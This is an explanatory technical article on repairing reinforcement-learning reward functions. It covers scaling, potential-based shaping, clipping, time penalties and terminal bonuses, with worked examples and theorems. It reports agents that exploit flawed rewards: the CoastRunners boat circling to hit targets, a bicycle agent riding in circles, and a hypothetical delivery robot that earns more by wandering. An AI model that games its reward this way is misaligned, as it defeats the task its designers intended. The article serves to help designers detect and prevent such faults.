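# Repairing a reward function without changing its goals: reweighting, time penalties and clipping

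## What a reward specification contains and what a repair must preserve

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer sets the program's task by writing the rule that assigns the reward, and often gets the rule wrong. For example, a robot meant to deliver parcels may earn more reward by driving around than by arriving. Designers usually respond by lowering a weight, adding a penalty or cutting off extreme values. Such an edit is a repair if it aims to correct some wrong comparisons between behaviours while leaving the other comparisons unchanged. Some edits provably leave the others unchanged, but some change the task, and the designer may not notice because the behaviour that prompted the edit now looks right.

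### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment (such as its cell on a grid or the positions of the pieces on a chessboard), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in every state. An episode is one run of the task. It ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as a goal or a crash, after which it receives no further reward, or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

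The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often make later rewards count for less by means of a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35 per cent of its original value. With γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

Both the environment and the policy can involve chance, so one policy can produce many different returns. Learning algorithms are therefore designed to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over the episodes a policy would generate. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write this as J(π) in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Policy A ranks above policy B whenever J(A) is greater than J(B). This ranking of behaviours includes every policy, even those the designer never thought about.

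Knox gives an example in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal cell in the least average time, and it receives a reward of -1 for every move until it arrives. The return is then minus the number of moves, so faster policies rank above slower ones, as they should. Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The return now counts moves towards the goal, and the agent can make as many of those as it likes by repeatedly stepping away and coming back, so it gets the highest return by never arriving.

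### The parts a designer edits

The ranking depends on the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode as well as the reward function, so a reward specification includes all three. Knox and colleagues add the duration of a time step, and regard it as a warning sign when a research paper omits any of these. The time step matters because halving it doubles the total from a constant per-step reward over the same minute of driving.

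Most hand-written reward functions are weighted sums. Each term measures something, and its weight sets the rate at which the agent can trade that thing against the others. *CrossEnv* (2026), a method for generating long tasks on which to train AI agents, has a typical example. For four of its task levels, the agent's reward at the end of a task consists of:

- 0.85 times the increase in the share of task checks that pass;
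- minus 0.20 times the increase in the share of constraints that the agent violates;
- minus 0.01 for each invalid action;
- plus 0.10 for passing every execution check with a valid final answer;
- plus up to 0.05 for efficiency, if the agent has also followed a set procedure for discovering its tools.

These weights imply comparisons that are not written in the formula. An agent that starts from zero, passes every check and violates every constraint earns 0.65 before bonuses, while an agent that does nothing earns 0. The designers may well want that ranking, but it depends on the difference between 0.85 and 0.20, so changing either weight to fix another problem also changes that difference.

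Clipping means cutting a reward, or one of its terms, to a fixed range. *CrossEnv* clips its efficiency measure to between 0 and 1. On one of its levels, an agent gets the full bonus for finishing in 18 turns, half of it for 25 and none for 32. Finishing in 12 turns earns no more than finishing in 18, because the measure cannot exceed 1. Normalisation, a related edit, rescales and sometimes shifts rewards using statistics that the program measures during training.

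Many specifications also add a constant to the reward at every step. A positive constant is called a living reward, or an alive or survival bonus. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move from examples of human motion, includes one to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. A negative constant is called a time penalty, such as the penalty of 1 per move on Knox's grid. A terminal bonus is a one-off reward or penalty for ending the episode in a particular way.

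A shaping term is an extra reward that the designer adds to speed up learning rather than to state the goal. Shaping is tempting when the real reward comes only at the end of a long task, since an untrained agent may almost never get that far. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state s a number, its potential Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged. Most shaping in practice does not take this form. Knox observes that most reinforcement-learning problems have a single reward function with the shaping already mixed in, so a designer who adjusts what looks like a shaping term may be changing the task.

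### Two agents that learned to go in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

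Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and illustrates the fault with a short line of states that has a goal worth 100 at one end. Each step has a reward of −1, and the designer tries to help by adding 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns the agent 1. If the episode has no limit, the agent can collect more than 100 without ever reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping would also subtract 3 for each step back, so the round trip would lose 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

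*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a later and better-known case. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives players points for hitting targets along the route, not for advancing round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

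DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That fits the mathematics, though the researchers at OpenAI used the game's own score and added no shaping reward themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes rewards that encode steps on the way to the goal along with the goal itself, which covers both the bicycle and the boat. How to fix such a case is less clear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, where the designer should change what the agent earns reward for, from loosely constrained environments, where the designer should change the environment, but concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. The boat race is close to that boundary, because a designer could either reward progress around the course or stop the targets from reappearing.

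### A delivery robot

The same kind of fault appears in a constructed example small enough to work by hand. A delivery robot has at most 100 steps per episode, and its rewards are not discounted. It gets +1 for every step, +10 for delivering its parcel, which takes 8 steps, and −5 for crashing. Either delivering the parcel or crashing ends the episode.

| Behaviour | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
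| Deliver promptly | 8 × 1 + 10 | 18 |
| Wander until time runs out | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Stand idle until time runs out | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Crash at step 2 | 2 × 1 − 5 | −3 |

The fault is that wandering earns more than delivering, 100 to 18. The designer presumably added the living reward to keep the robot from crashing, and in that respect it works, since standing idle earns 100 and crashing earns −3. Any repair should keep the reward for standing idle above the reward for crashing.

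The living reward causes distortions beyond those in the table. A crash at step 24 earns 24 − 5 = 19, which is more than a prompt delivery earns. A robot that dawdles for 92 steps and then delivers on step 100 earns 110, the maximum. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions that language models write, warns more generally that bonuses repeated on every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. It adds that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids this accumulation but can still change which trajectories rank higher. For simplicity, the example covers only the four behaviours in the table.

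### How much of the old order to keep

A designer repairing this reward has to decide what the repair must preserve. The safety meaning of a reward is the set of comparisons between outcomes, and the acceptable risks, that the designer wants every version of the reward to preserve. The designer can require a repair to preserve this meaning at three strengths: the same best policy, the same ranking of all policies, or the same acceptable risk.

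The weakest requirement for a repair is that it keep the best policy the same, and this may be too weak. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid in which one cell is a goal and another is a fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" determines the best policy, but it doesn't determine whether walking straight into the fire is better or worse than standing still at the start. Similarly, two rewards for the delivery robot could both rank prompt delivery highest while only one ranks standing idle above crashing.

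Training often ends before reaching the best policy, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies, not only which one is best. For example, a half-trained robot that cannot yet find its way to the door can in effect only idle or crash, and how the reward ranks those two policies determines which it learns.

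A reward function also specifies which risks are acceptable. Two reward functions can rank every certain outcome in the same order and still rank gambles differently. Knox assigns a self-driving car a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Any passenger would put the three outcomes in that order. But a policy that succeeds on 90 per cent of trips and crashes on 10 per cent has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked, and few passengers would agree with that ranking.

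The indifference point puts a number on this. It is the success probability p at which attempting the task and declining it have the same expected return. Knox and colleagues, who apply the calculation to published driving rewards, start from the equation

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

which gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

For the car, p is 50/60, or about 83 per cent. Driving therefore ranks above staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. If the designer changes the crash reward from −50 to −5, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the indifference point drops to one third. Raising it to 99 per cent would require a crash reward of −990.

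A ranking of all policies carries some of this information, since a policy that crashes on half its trips has its own place in the order. That policy ranks below staying parked if the reward for a crash is −50, but above it if the reward is −5. The ranking leaves out gambles that no available policy produces now but that a wet road or a worn brake might produce later. Skalse and colleagues treat preferences over all such gambles, which they call lotteries, separately from the policy ranking, and prove that only a few kinds of change to a reward preserve these preferences.

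The delivery robot's reward has no indifference point. With idling at 100, delivering at 18 and crashing at −3, the formula gives 103/21, or about 4.9, which is not a probability. Idling would score higher than even a guaranteed delivery, so the old reward contains no risk threshold to preserve. A repair that puts delivering above idling and keeps idling above crashing creates an indifference point, but its value depends on numbers that the designer may have picked for other reasons. The designer therefore has to choose an acceptable level of risk and check the new reward against it.

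### The comparisons to correct and the comparisons to hold

Before editing a reward function, the designer needs to list which comparisons between behaviors to correct and which to preserve. For the robot, the only comparison to correct is that delivering should score higher than wandering, and the only one to preserve is that standing idle should score higher than crashing. An edit can achieve either of these without the other, as replacing the +1 with a time penalty may do, depending on the size of the penalty.

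In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) knew of no earlier work that clearly defined either a misspecified objective or the successful resolution of one. They define a person's expectations as limits on how often the agent should visit certain states (for a crash, the limit would be zero). A reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for the agent breaks an expectation. This test detects a reward that makes wandering optimal. But because it applies only to optimal policies, a reward that ranks delivery first, crashing second and idling last could still pass. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set a standard that can accommodate both lists. They call a reward function human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories, where a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode.

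*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds the two lists into the training. The method adds a learned correction to an existing reward and fits it to people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Where the existing reward already orders a pair correctly, one part of the training objective pulls the correction towards zero. Another part deals with pairs in the wrong order, but the data don't determine whether to raise the reward for the better trajectory or lower it for the worse one. For the robot, either raising the reward for delivery or lowering the reward for wandering would fix the fault. However, lowering the reward for wandering also lowers the reward for standing idle, which weakens the comparison the designer wanted to preserve.

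*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a single score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, for how closely the ranking of trajectories produced by a reward and discount factor matches a person's own ranking. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a form of it for pairs of trajectories. If P pairs agree, Q disagree and there are no ties, the score is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from −1 to 1. The robot's reward gets two comparisons right (idling over crashing, delivering over crashing) and one wrong (delivering over idling), so it scores 1/3. A faulty repair that ranked delivering first, crashing second and idling last would also get two right and one wrong and score 1/3, although the robot would now do better to crash than to stand still. The coefficient is a reasonable guide to overall agreement on a long list of comparisons, but a designer still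 has to check which ones changed.

For some pairs of lists, no repair exists. Abel and colleagues prove that no reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state can express certain orderings of policies. Their simplest example is a grid task, "always move in the same direction". No such reward can rank the four policies that each keep to one direction above all the others. For a finite environment, a designer can write each comparison as a linear inequality on the rewards, and an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether any reward satisfies them all. The result holds only for that environment. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer whose robot serves two buildings has to test the lists against the two together.

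## Theory: changes that provably keep the ranking of behaviours

Some edits need no checking against a list of comparisons, because they cannot change the order of any two policies. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified all of them. They study programs that infer a reward function from observed behaviour, so they needed to know when two reward functions express the same goal. They proved that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of the following edits turns one into the other:

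- positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number;
- potential-based shaping, using the same discount factor as the agent;
- redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but leaves the action's expected reward as it was.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can reach every state. These edits never change the ranking, and any other edit changes how at least one pair of behaviours compares.

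A repair has to correct at least one comparison between behaviours, so these edits alone can't repair a reward. For the delivery robot, scaling, shaping and redistribution will never rank delivering (18) above wandering (100). The edits are useful when a reward already ranks behaviours correctly. A designer can then use them, for example, to add hints that speed up learning or to bring rewards into a convenient numerical range.

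### An example of each edit

Scaling is the simplest such change. If the designer multiplies all the delivery robot's rewards by 10, delivering earns 180, wandering and idling earn 1,000, and crashing earns −30, so the order stays the same. Scaling also preserves indifference points, because the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold. Multiplying only the delivery bonus by 10 would change the weights, and the theorem does not cover that.

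As an example of potential-based shaping, suppose the robot starts 8 steps from its customer and the potential of each position is minus the number of steps left. With no discounting, shaping adds 1 to the robot's reward for each step closer and subtracts 1 for each step further away. The gains and losses from a detour cancel, so shaping adds 8 to every completed delivery, whatever the route.

Redistribution needs an action with an uncertain outcome. In Knox's self-driving example, a trip with a 10 per cent chance of crashing had an expected return of 4. A designer could replace the separate rewards for arriving and crashing with a reward of 4 for either outcome, without changing any policy's expected return or its place in the ranking.

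This works only while the chance of a crash stays the same. If rain raises it to 30 per cent, the original reward gives 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, less than the 0 for staying parked, but the flat reward still gives 4. In their work on invariance, Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that is harmless in one can produce any expected reward in the other. Redistribution also includes arbitrary changes to rewards for events that never happen. For example, a designer could delete the penalty for brake failure without affecting training in a simulator where brakes never fail, but the omission would matter on the road.

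Redistribution can therefore keep the ranking of behaviours while leaving a reward that no longer indicates what is safe. A smaller set of edits preserves preferences over all gambles between trajectories. According to Skalse and colleagues, this set contains positive scaling, potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and changes to rewards that the agent can never receive.

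| Edit | Effect on each policy's expected return | Ranking safe if outcome probabilities change? | Ranking safe if the discount factor changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling by c | Multiplies it by c | Yes | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping | Shifts it by the same amount for every policy | Yes | No, unless the designer recomputes the term |
| Redistribution over next states | None | No | Yes |

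The proof that only scaling, shaping and redistribution keep the ranking of policies starts by describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later occasions less. The expected return is the sum of each frequency times the expected reward for that action in that state, so it is linear in the frequencies. Two linear functions can order all the policies in the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling the reward accounts for the multiple, and shaping can add the constant through the potential of the starting states. Skalse and Abate then count dimensions to show that two rewards giving every policy the same expected return can differ only by shaping and redistribution.

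A designer who cares only about the best policy has much more freedom. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates the condition for that case. The designer may choose any new value for each state, then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. Idling and crashing could therefore swap places in the ranking, so this standard is too weak for most repairs.

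### Why potential-based shaping cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell's result of 1999 rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The step from s₀ to s₁ adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the reward. The next step adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which the return multiplies by γ because it comes one step later. The total from shaping is

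[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on along the line. Only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose where it starts, so Φ(s₀) affects every policy equally. If the episode never ends, γ < 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. Every policy's expected return then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

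Jenner and colleagues compare this to gravity, where the energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the start and finish but not on the route. They also strengthen the converse result of Ng and colleagues, that potential-based shaping is the only added term that keeps the best policies the same whatever the environment's transition probabilities. A designer may also know which moves are possible, for instance that a robot cannot pass through walls. Jenner and colleagues prove that this knowledge permits no other kind of shaping, provided the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches.

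The cancellation also requires the shaping term to include the agent's discount factor, which is easy to leave out. Suppose the designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for an agent that discounts by 0.99, and one state has a potential of 100 while the others have 0. The agent gets 100 for entering that state and loses nothing by staying, so it can keep the 100 by remaining there. The correct term would give it 99 for entering and subtract 1 for each further step, and the discounted penalties over an endless stay would cancel the 99. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions make a difference, a mismatched discount factor combined with a large enough potential can change the best policy.

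### The potential at the end of an episode

Most training episodes end, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and its size depends on where the agent finishes. In the delivery example, the robot collects 8 from shaping when it delivers, because it moves from a potential of −8 to 0. If it crashes 6 steps from the customer, it collects only 2. Shaping therefore widens the gap between delivering and crashing by 6. This changes the task, although the designer might welcome the change, and other potentials would narrow the gap or reverse it.

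Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of a reversal. An agent starts in a state with potential 0 and has two actions, each leading to a different terminal state.

| Terminal state | Reward | Potential | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1000 | 1000γ |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent should choose g₂. With shaping, it gets a higher return from g₁ whenever 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, that is, when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Designers normally use discount factors far above that. At γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 900 for g₁ and 109 for g₂.

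Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes the problem, and the shaped returns in the example go back to 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier proposed making the final shaping reward zero, but the sum then ends with the potential of the last state before the terminal one, and two such states can differ in potential as much as g₁ and g₂. Ng and colleagues did not consider what potential the goal states should have, which left a gap in their published guarantee.

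The rule also applies when a time limit cuts off an episode in an ordinary state. That state's potential must be zero when the episode ends there, but can keep its usual value whenever the agent passes through. Episodes of moderate length still need the rule despite discounting, because with γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the final potential remains after 100 steps.

The correct shaping term can look wrong to someone watching the rewards. If the robot crashes 6 steps from the customer, the step into the terminal state earns 0 − (−6) = 6 from shaping, which looks like a reward for crashing. This brings its total from shaping to 8, the same as for a delivery, so shaping favours neither outcome. The designer could avoid this by adding 8 to every potential except the terminal ones, so that the robot starts at 0 and gains potential as it approaches. But the robot would then lose 7 on the step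 that completes the delivery. Removing either the gain of 6 or the loss of 7 would bring back the distortion.

The effect of adding a constant reward at every step also depends on whether and how the task ends. Adding the constant is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential if the task never ends, but not if the agent can affect when the episode stops.

### What clipping does to a shaping term

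A designer who worries that large shaping terms will destabilise training may clip each one to a fixed range. This breaks the cancellation. Consider three states X, Y and Z with potentials 0, 1 and 3, and no discounting. An agent that goes round the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X collects the following:

| Step | Shaping term | Clipped to between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 1 | 1 |
| Y to Z | 2 | 1 |
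| Z to X | −3 | −1 |
| Whole lap | 0 | 1 |

With clipping, the agent earns 1 for every lap. In 99 steps it can complete 33 laps and collect 33, which is more than the delivery robot's bonus of 10. In the opposite direction, the original terms are 3, −2 and −1, and the clipped terms are 1, −1 and −1, so the agent loses 1 per lap. The agent gains by climbing in small steps and coming down in one large step, because clipping reduces the total reward for the climb from 3 to 2 and the penalty for the descent from 3 to 1. The agent on Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle gained from a similar imbalance.

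Clipping can change the ranking of behaviours even if it seldom affects the term during early training. One large drop that the agent can reach repeatedly is enough, and an agent that maximises reward will tend to return to it. Clipping the whole reward, as researchers have done for Atari games, also clips the task reward.

One safer way to keep the terms small is to clip the potential before taking differences. If the designer limits the potentials to between 0 and 1, they become 0, 1 and 1, the terms become 1, 0 and −1, and these add up to 0 over the lap. The clipped potential is still a potential, so the proof still applies. However, Y and Z now have the same potential, so the agent gets no guidance between them.

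Dividing the whole term by a constant keeps that guidance. Dividing by 3 gives 1/3, 2/3 and −1, which also sum to zero. But the designer has to know the largest jump in advance, because updating the divisor during training makes the potential change over time.

A designer can also fade the shaping out by multiplying it by a weight that falls to zero during training. Laps may earn something while the weight is falling, but once it reaches zero, the agent learns from the task reward alone. This works even for a shaping term that is not potential-based. Training has to continue long enough afterwards for the agent to unlearn any habits it picked up from the shaping.

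### Limiting the total instead of each step

Shaping of any form is safe for large differences if its total is small. Suppose the shaping rewards in any episode add up to no more than B in size, after discounting if the agent discounts. Shaping can then lower the better policy's expected return by at most B and raise the worse one's by at most B. Writing J for the original expected return and J′ for the shaped one, this gives

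J′(π₁) − J′(π₂) ≥ [J(π₁) − B] − [J(π₂) + B] = J(π₁) − J(π₂) − 2B.

If π₁ was ahead by more than 2B, it is still ahead. For example, if delivering earns 10 and crashing earns −5, the gap is 15 and any shaping with B = 7 leaves delivering on top. With B = 8, the order can reverse, because delivering could fall to 2 while crashing rises to 3. If the shaping only adds bonuses that total between 0 and B, a gap larger than B is enough to preserve the order.

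The limit has to apply to the total shaping over an episode. Clipping each step's shaping to between −1 and 1 still allows a total anywhere from −100 to 100 over a 100-step episode, so the ranking of two behaviours is guaranteed only if their original returns differ by more than 200. That is why the clipped loop could do so much damage. Five milestone bonuses of 0.5, each available only once, can total at most 2.5.

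This guarantee is weaker than the ranking theorem because it doesn't cover small gaps, so two delivery routes that differ by a few steps may swap ranks. It does suit a designer who only needs to preserve large differences, such as idling over crashing, and it requires no potential function. It also bounds the harm from neglecting a terminal potential. If all potentials lie between −M and M, the leftover term is at most M in size and can reverse only gaps up to 2M. In Grześ's example, the potentials run up to 1,000 and the gap is only 100, so the bound allows a reversal.

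### Shaping that changes during training

A program may learn the potential during training, or update it as a person gives advice. The cancellation can still hold if the program uses the same number for a state when the agent arrives and when it leaves. If the potential of Y is 1 when the agent enters, the agent receives 1 and must lose 1 when it leaves, even if the program has since raised the potential to 2. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by Devlin and Kudenko that established this guarantee for changing potentials.

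Behboudian and colleagues mainly study dynamic potential-based advice, a method meant to turn any advice into safe shaping. For example, an adviser might give 1 point whenever the agent moves right or down. The program learns a potential for each state-action pair so that the differences between successive potentials reproduce the advice. The method's inventors argued that the best policy would stay the same as long as all the potentials started at zero.

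Behboudian and colleagues, who include the lead inventor, showed that this is false. Once the agent has learned the potential, the shaping term equals the advice, so the agent is effectively maximising the task reward plus the advice. Shaping lowers the value of each action by that action's current potential. If the potential depends only on the state, all actions in that state are lowered equally and their ranking stays the same. Here the potential differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. The original argument used the potential at the start of training, which was zero, to correct for this, but the correction requires the current potential.

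They tested this on a grid of four cells in which the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the adviser rewarded moves away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent using the published method did not settle on the best policy, and extra exploration did not help. The researchers then restored the guarantee by adding the current potential back before the agent chose each action, and the agent found the best policy. However, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, even when the advice was good, so there was no longer a reason to use the method.

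Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns the value of each action from the task reward, and separately learns what the advice implies. It adds the advice to its action values only when choosing what to do, with a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0. The agent found the best policy on the small grid despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. However, the researchers tuned the speed of the fading to the quality of the advice, removing bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50 on the small grid. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot do this, and may remove good advice too early, which slows learning, or keep bad advice too long, which wastes much of the early training.

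Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, raise a similar problem. They shrink as states become familiar, and they are not generally differences of potentials. A designer can cancel them with a penalty at the end of each episode that offsets all the bonuses the agent has received. Suppose the agent receives bonuses of 3, 2 and 1 on its first three steps and the episode ends on the fourth. Without discounting, the penalty is 6. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses are worth 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61 at the start of the episode, and a penalty on the fourth step is multiplied by 0.729, so it has to be about 7.7. The bonuses and penalty then total zero in every episode, so they cannot affect the ranking. In long episodes the penalty becomes impractically large. With γ = 0.99, offsetting a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier takes a penalty about 23,000 times the size of the bonus.

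Many learning algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly, so if the potential changes during training, the record can mix old and new shaping terms. Suppose the potentials of X, Y and Z double from 0, 1 and 3 to 0, 2 and 6. If the record holds an old step from Z to X, with a shaping term of −3, and new steps from X to Y and from Y to Z, with terms of 2 and 4, the loop appears to add 3 to the reward per lap, although it adds nothing under either set of potentials alone. Recomputing all the stored shaping terms with the current potentials removes this error. The agent's value estimates will still reflect the old potentials until further training updates them.

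### Measuring how far two rewards disagree

The ranking theorem shows whether a change to the reward preserves the ranking of behaviours, but a designer may also want to know how large the change is. The numerical difference between the old and new rewards is a misleading measure. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but leaves the ranking the same. If the rewards are all very small, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses the ranking.

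*STARC* (standardised reward comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that avoid this. To compare two rewards, the method first replaces each with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping or redistribution. It then divides each representative by its size, which removes differences in scale, and measures the distance between the results. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike.

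One way to find the representative is to pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and work out its expected future reward V(s) from each state. The standardised reward for taking action a in state s is the expected value of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

This is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, followed by averaging over next states. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version that chooses the representative with the smallest numbers and scales the distance from 0 to 1.

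To illustrate this version, suppose an agent with only one state repeatedly chooses between three actions that earn 10, 0 and −50, the values from the self-driving car example. In this never-ending task, standardising means subtracting the average. Adding 100 to all three rewards gives a distance of 0. Changing −50 to −5 gives a distance of about 0.28, although the order of the three actions is the same. The distance is above 0 because, as with the car, the change alters the ranking of policies: one that chooses the best and worst actions equally often used to rank below always choosing the middle action, and now ranks above it.

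The distance also limits how much harm a substitution can do. Suppose a designer trains on reward R₂ in place of R₁, and R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then the loss by the standard of R₁ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the distance and U is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues, in the STARC paper, prove a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD.

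The distance is harder to use in large environments, where a program has to estimate it from samples. The same researchers estimated the distance between the task reward and several alternatives in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, on a scale from 0 to 2. A version that differed only by potential-based shaping should have scored 0, but scored about 0.9. A reward with a second target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the reversed reward 1.71. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but their sizes are wrong, probably because sampling errors can only add to the distance. A designer could use such estimates to compare several candidate edits, but not to confirm that an edit is harmless.

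### What the guarantee leaves open

These results all compare one reward with another, and none can establish that either is correct. Ng and colleagues' theorem is reassuring only if the original reward describes the task. If it doesn't, shaping that satisfies the theorem will preserve the fault and may help the agent find it sooner. If the STARC distance between the old and new rewards is zero after an attempted repair, the edit has corrected nothing. A distance above zero, like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, does not show which comparisons have changed.

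The results also concern how a reward ranks policies, but a partly trained agent may not follow that ranking. Its behaviour depends on what it has tried so far and how quickly it learns. Designers add shaping to change both, so two rewards that rank policies identically can produce different agents if training stops early. For example, Behboudian and colleagues' corrected method kept the best policy but took longer to reach it.

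Even full training does not always remove the difference. Some algorithms add a bonus for choosing actions randomly, so they do not maximise expected return alone. Skalse and colleagues prove in the invariance paper that potential-based shaping and redistribution do not change the resulting policy, but scaling can. For example, if an agent makes a single choice between actions that earn 1 and 0, and the randomness bonus has a weight of 1, the trained agent picks the better action about 73 per cent of the time. Multiplying both rewards by 10 without changing the bonus's weight raises this to more than 99.99 per cent.

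## Theory: living rewards, time penalties and terminal bonuses

Designers often replace a living reward with a time penalty when the agent delays finishing an episode to collect the reward. Changing +1 per step to −0.1 subtracts 1.1 from every reward. Although this constant is the same for every state and action, the change is neutral between behaviours only if the agent cannot affect how long the episode lasts.

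### What a constant adds to the return

Suppose the designer adds a constant c to the reward for every step. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor below 1, every return rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 100 to the return of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that adding (1 − γ)c to each reward raises the value of every state by exactly c and leaves the differences in value between states and between actions unchanged.

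An episode that ends after T steps collects only the first T terms of the sum, which come to

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or cT without discounting.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on its length, T. A positive constant gives the agent an incentive to prolong episodes, and a negative one gives it an incentive to shorten them. With γ = 0.99, an extra 1 per step adds 7.7 to the discounted return of an 8-step episode and 63.4 to that of a 100-step episode.

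Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in an endless task. In a task that ends, the constant is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but otherwise it can change the best policy, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains. For example, if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to each reward makes the best policy avoid the goal. Researchers sometimes state the result without this condition. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) includes a lemma that adding a constant to the reward never changes the best policy. Its proof shifts all the action values by a constant, but the value of a terminal state stays at zero.

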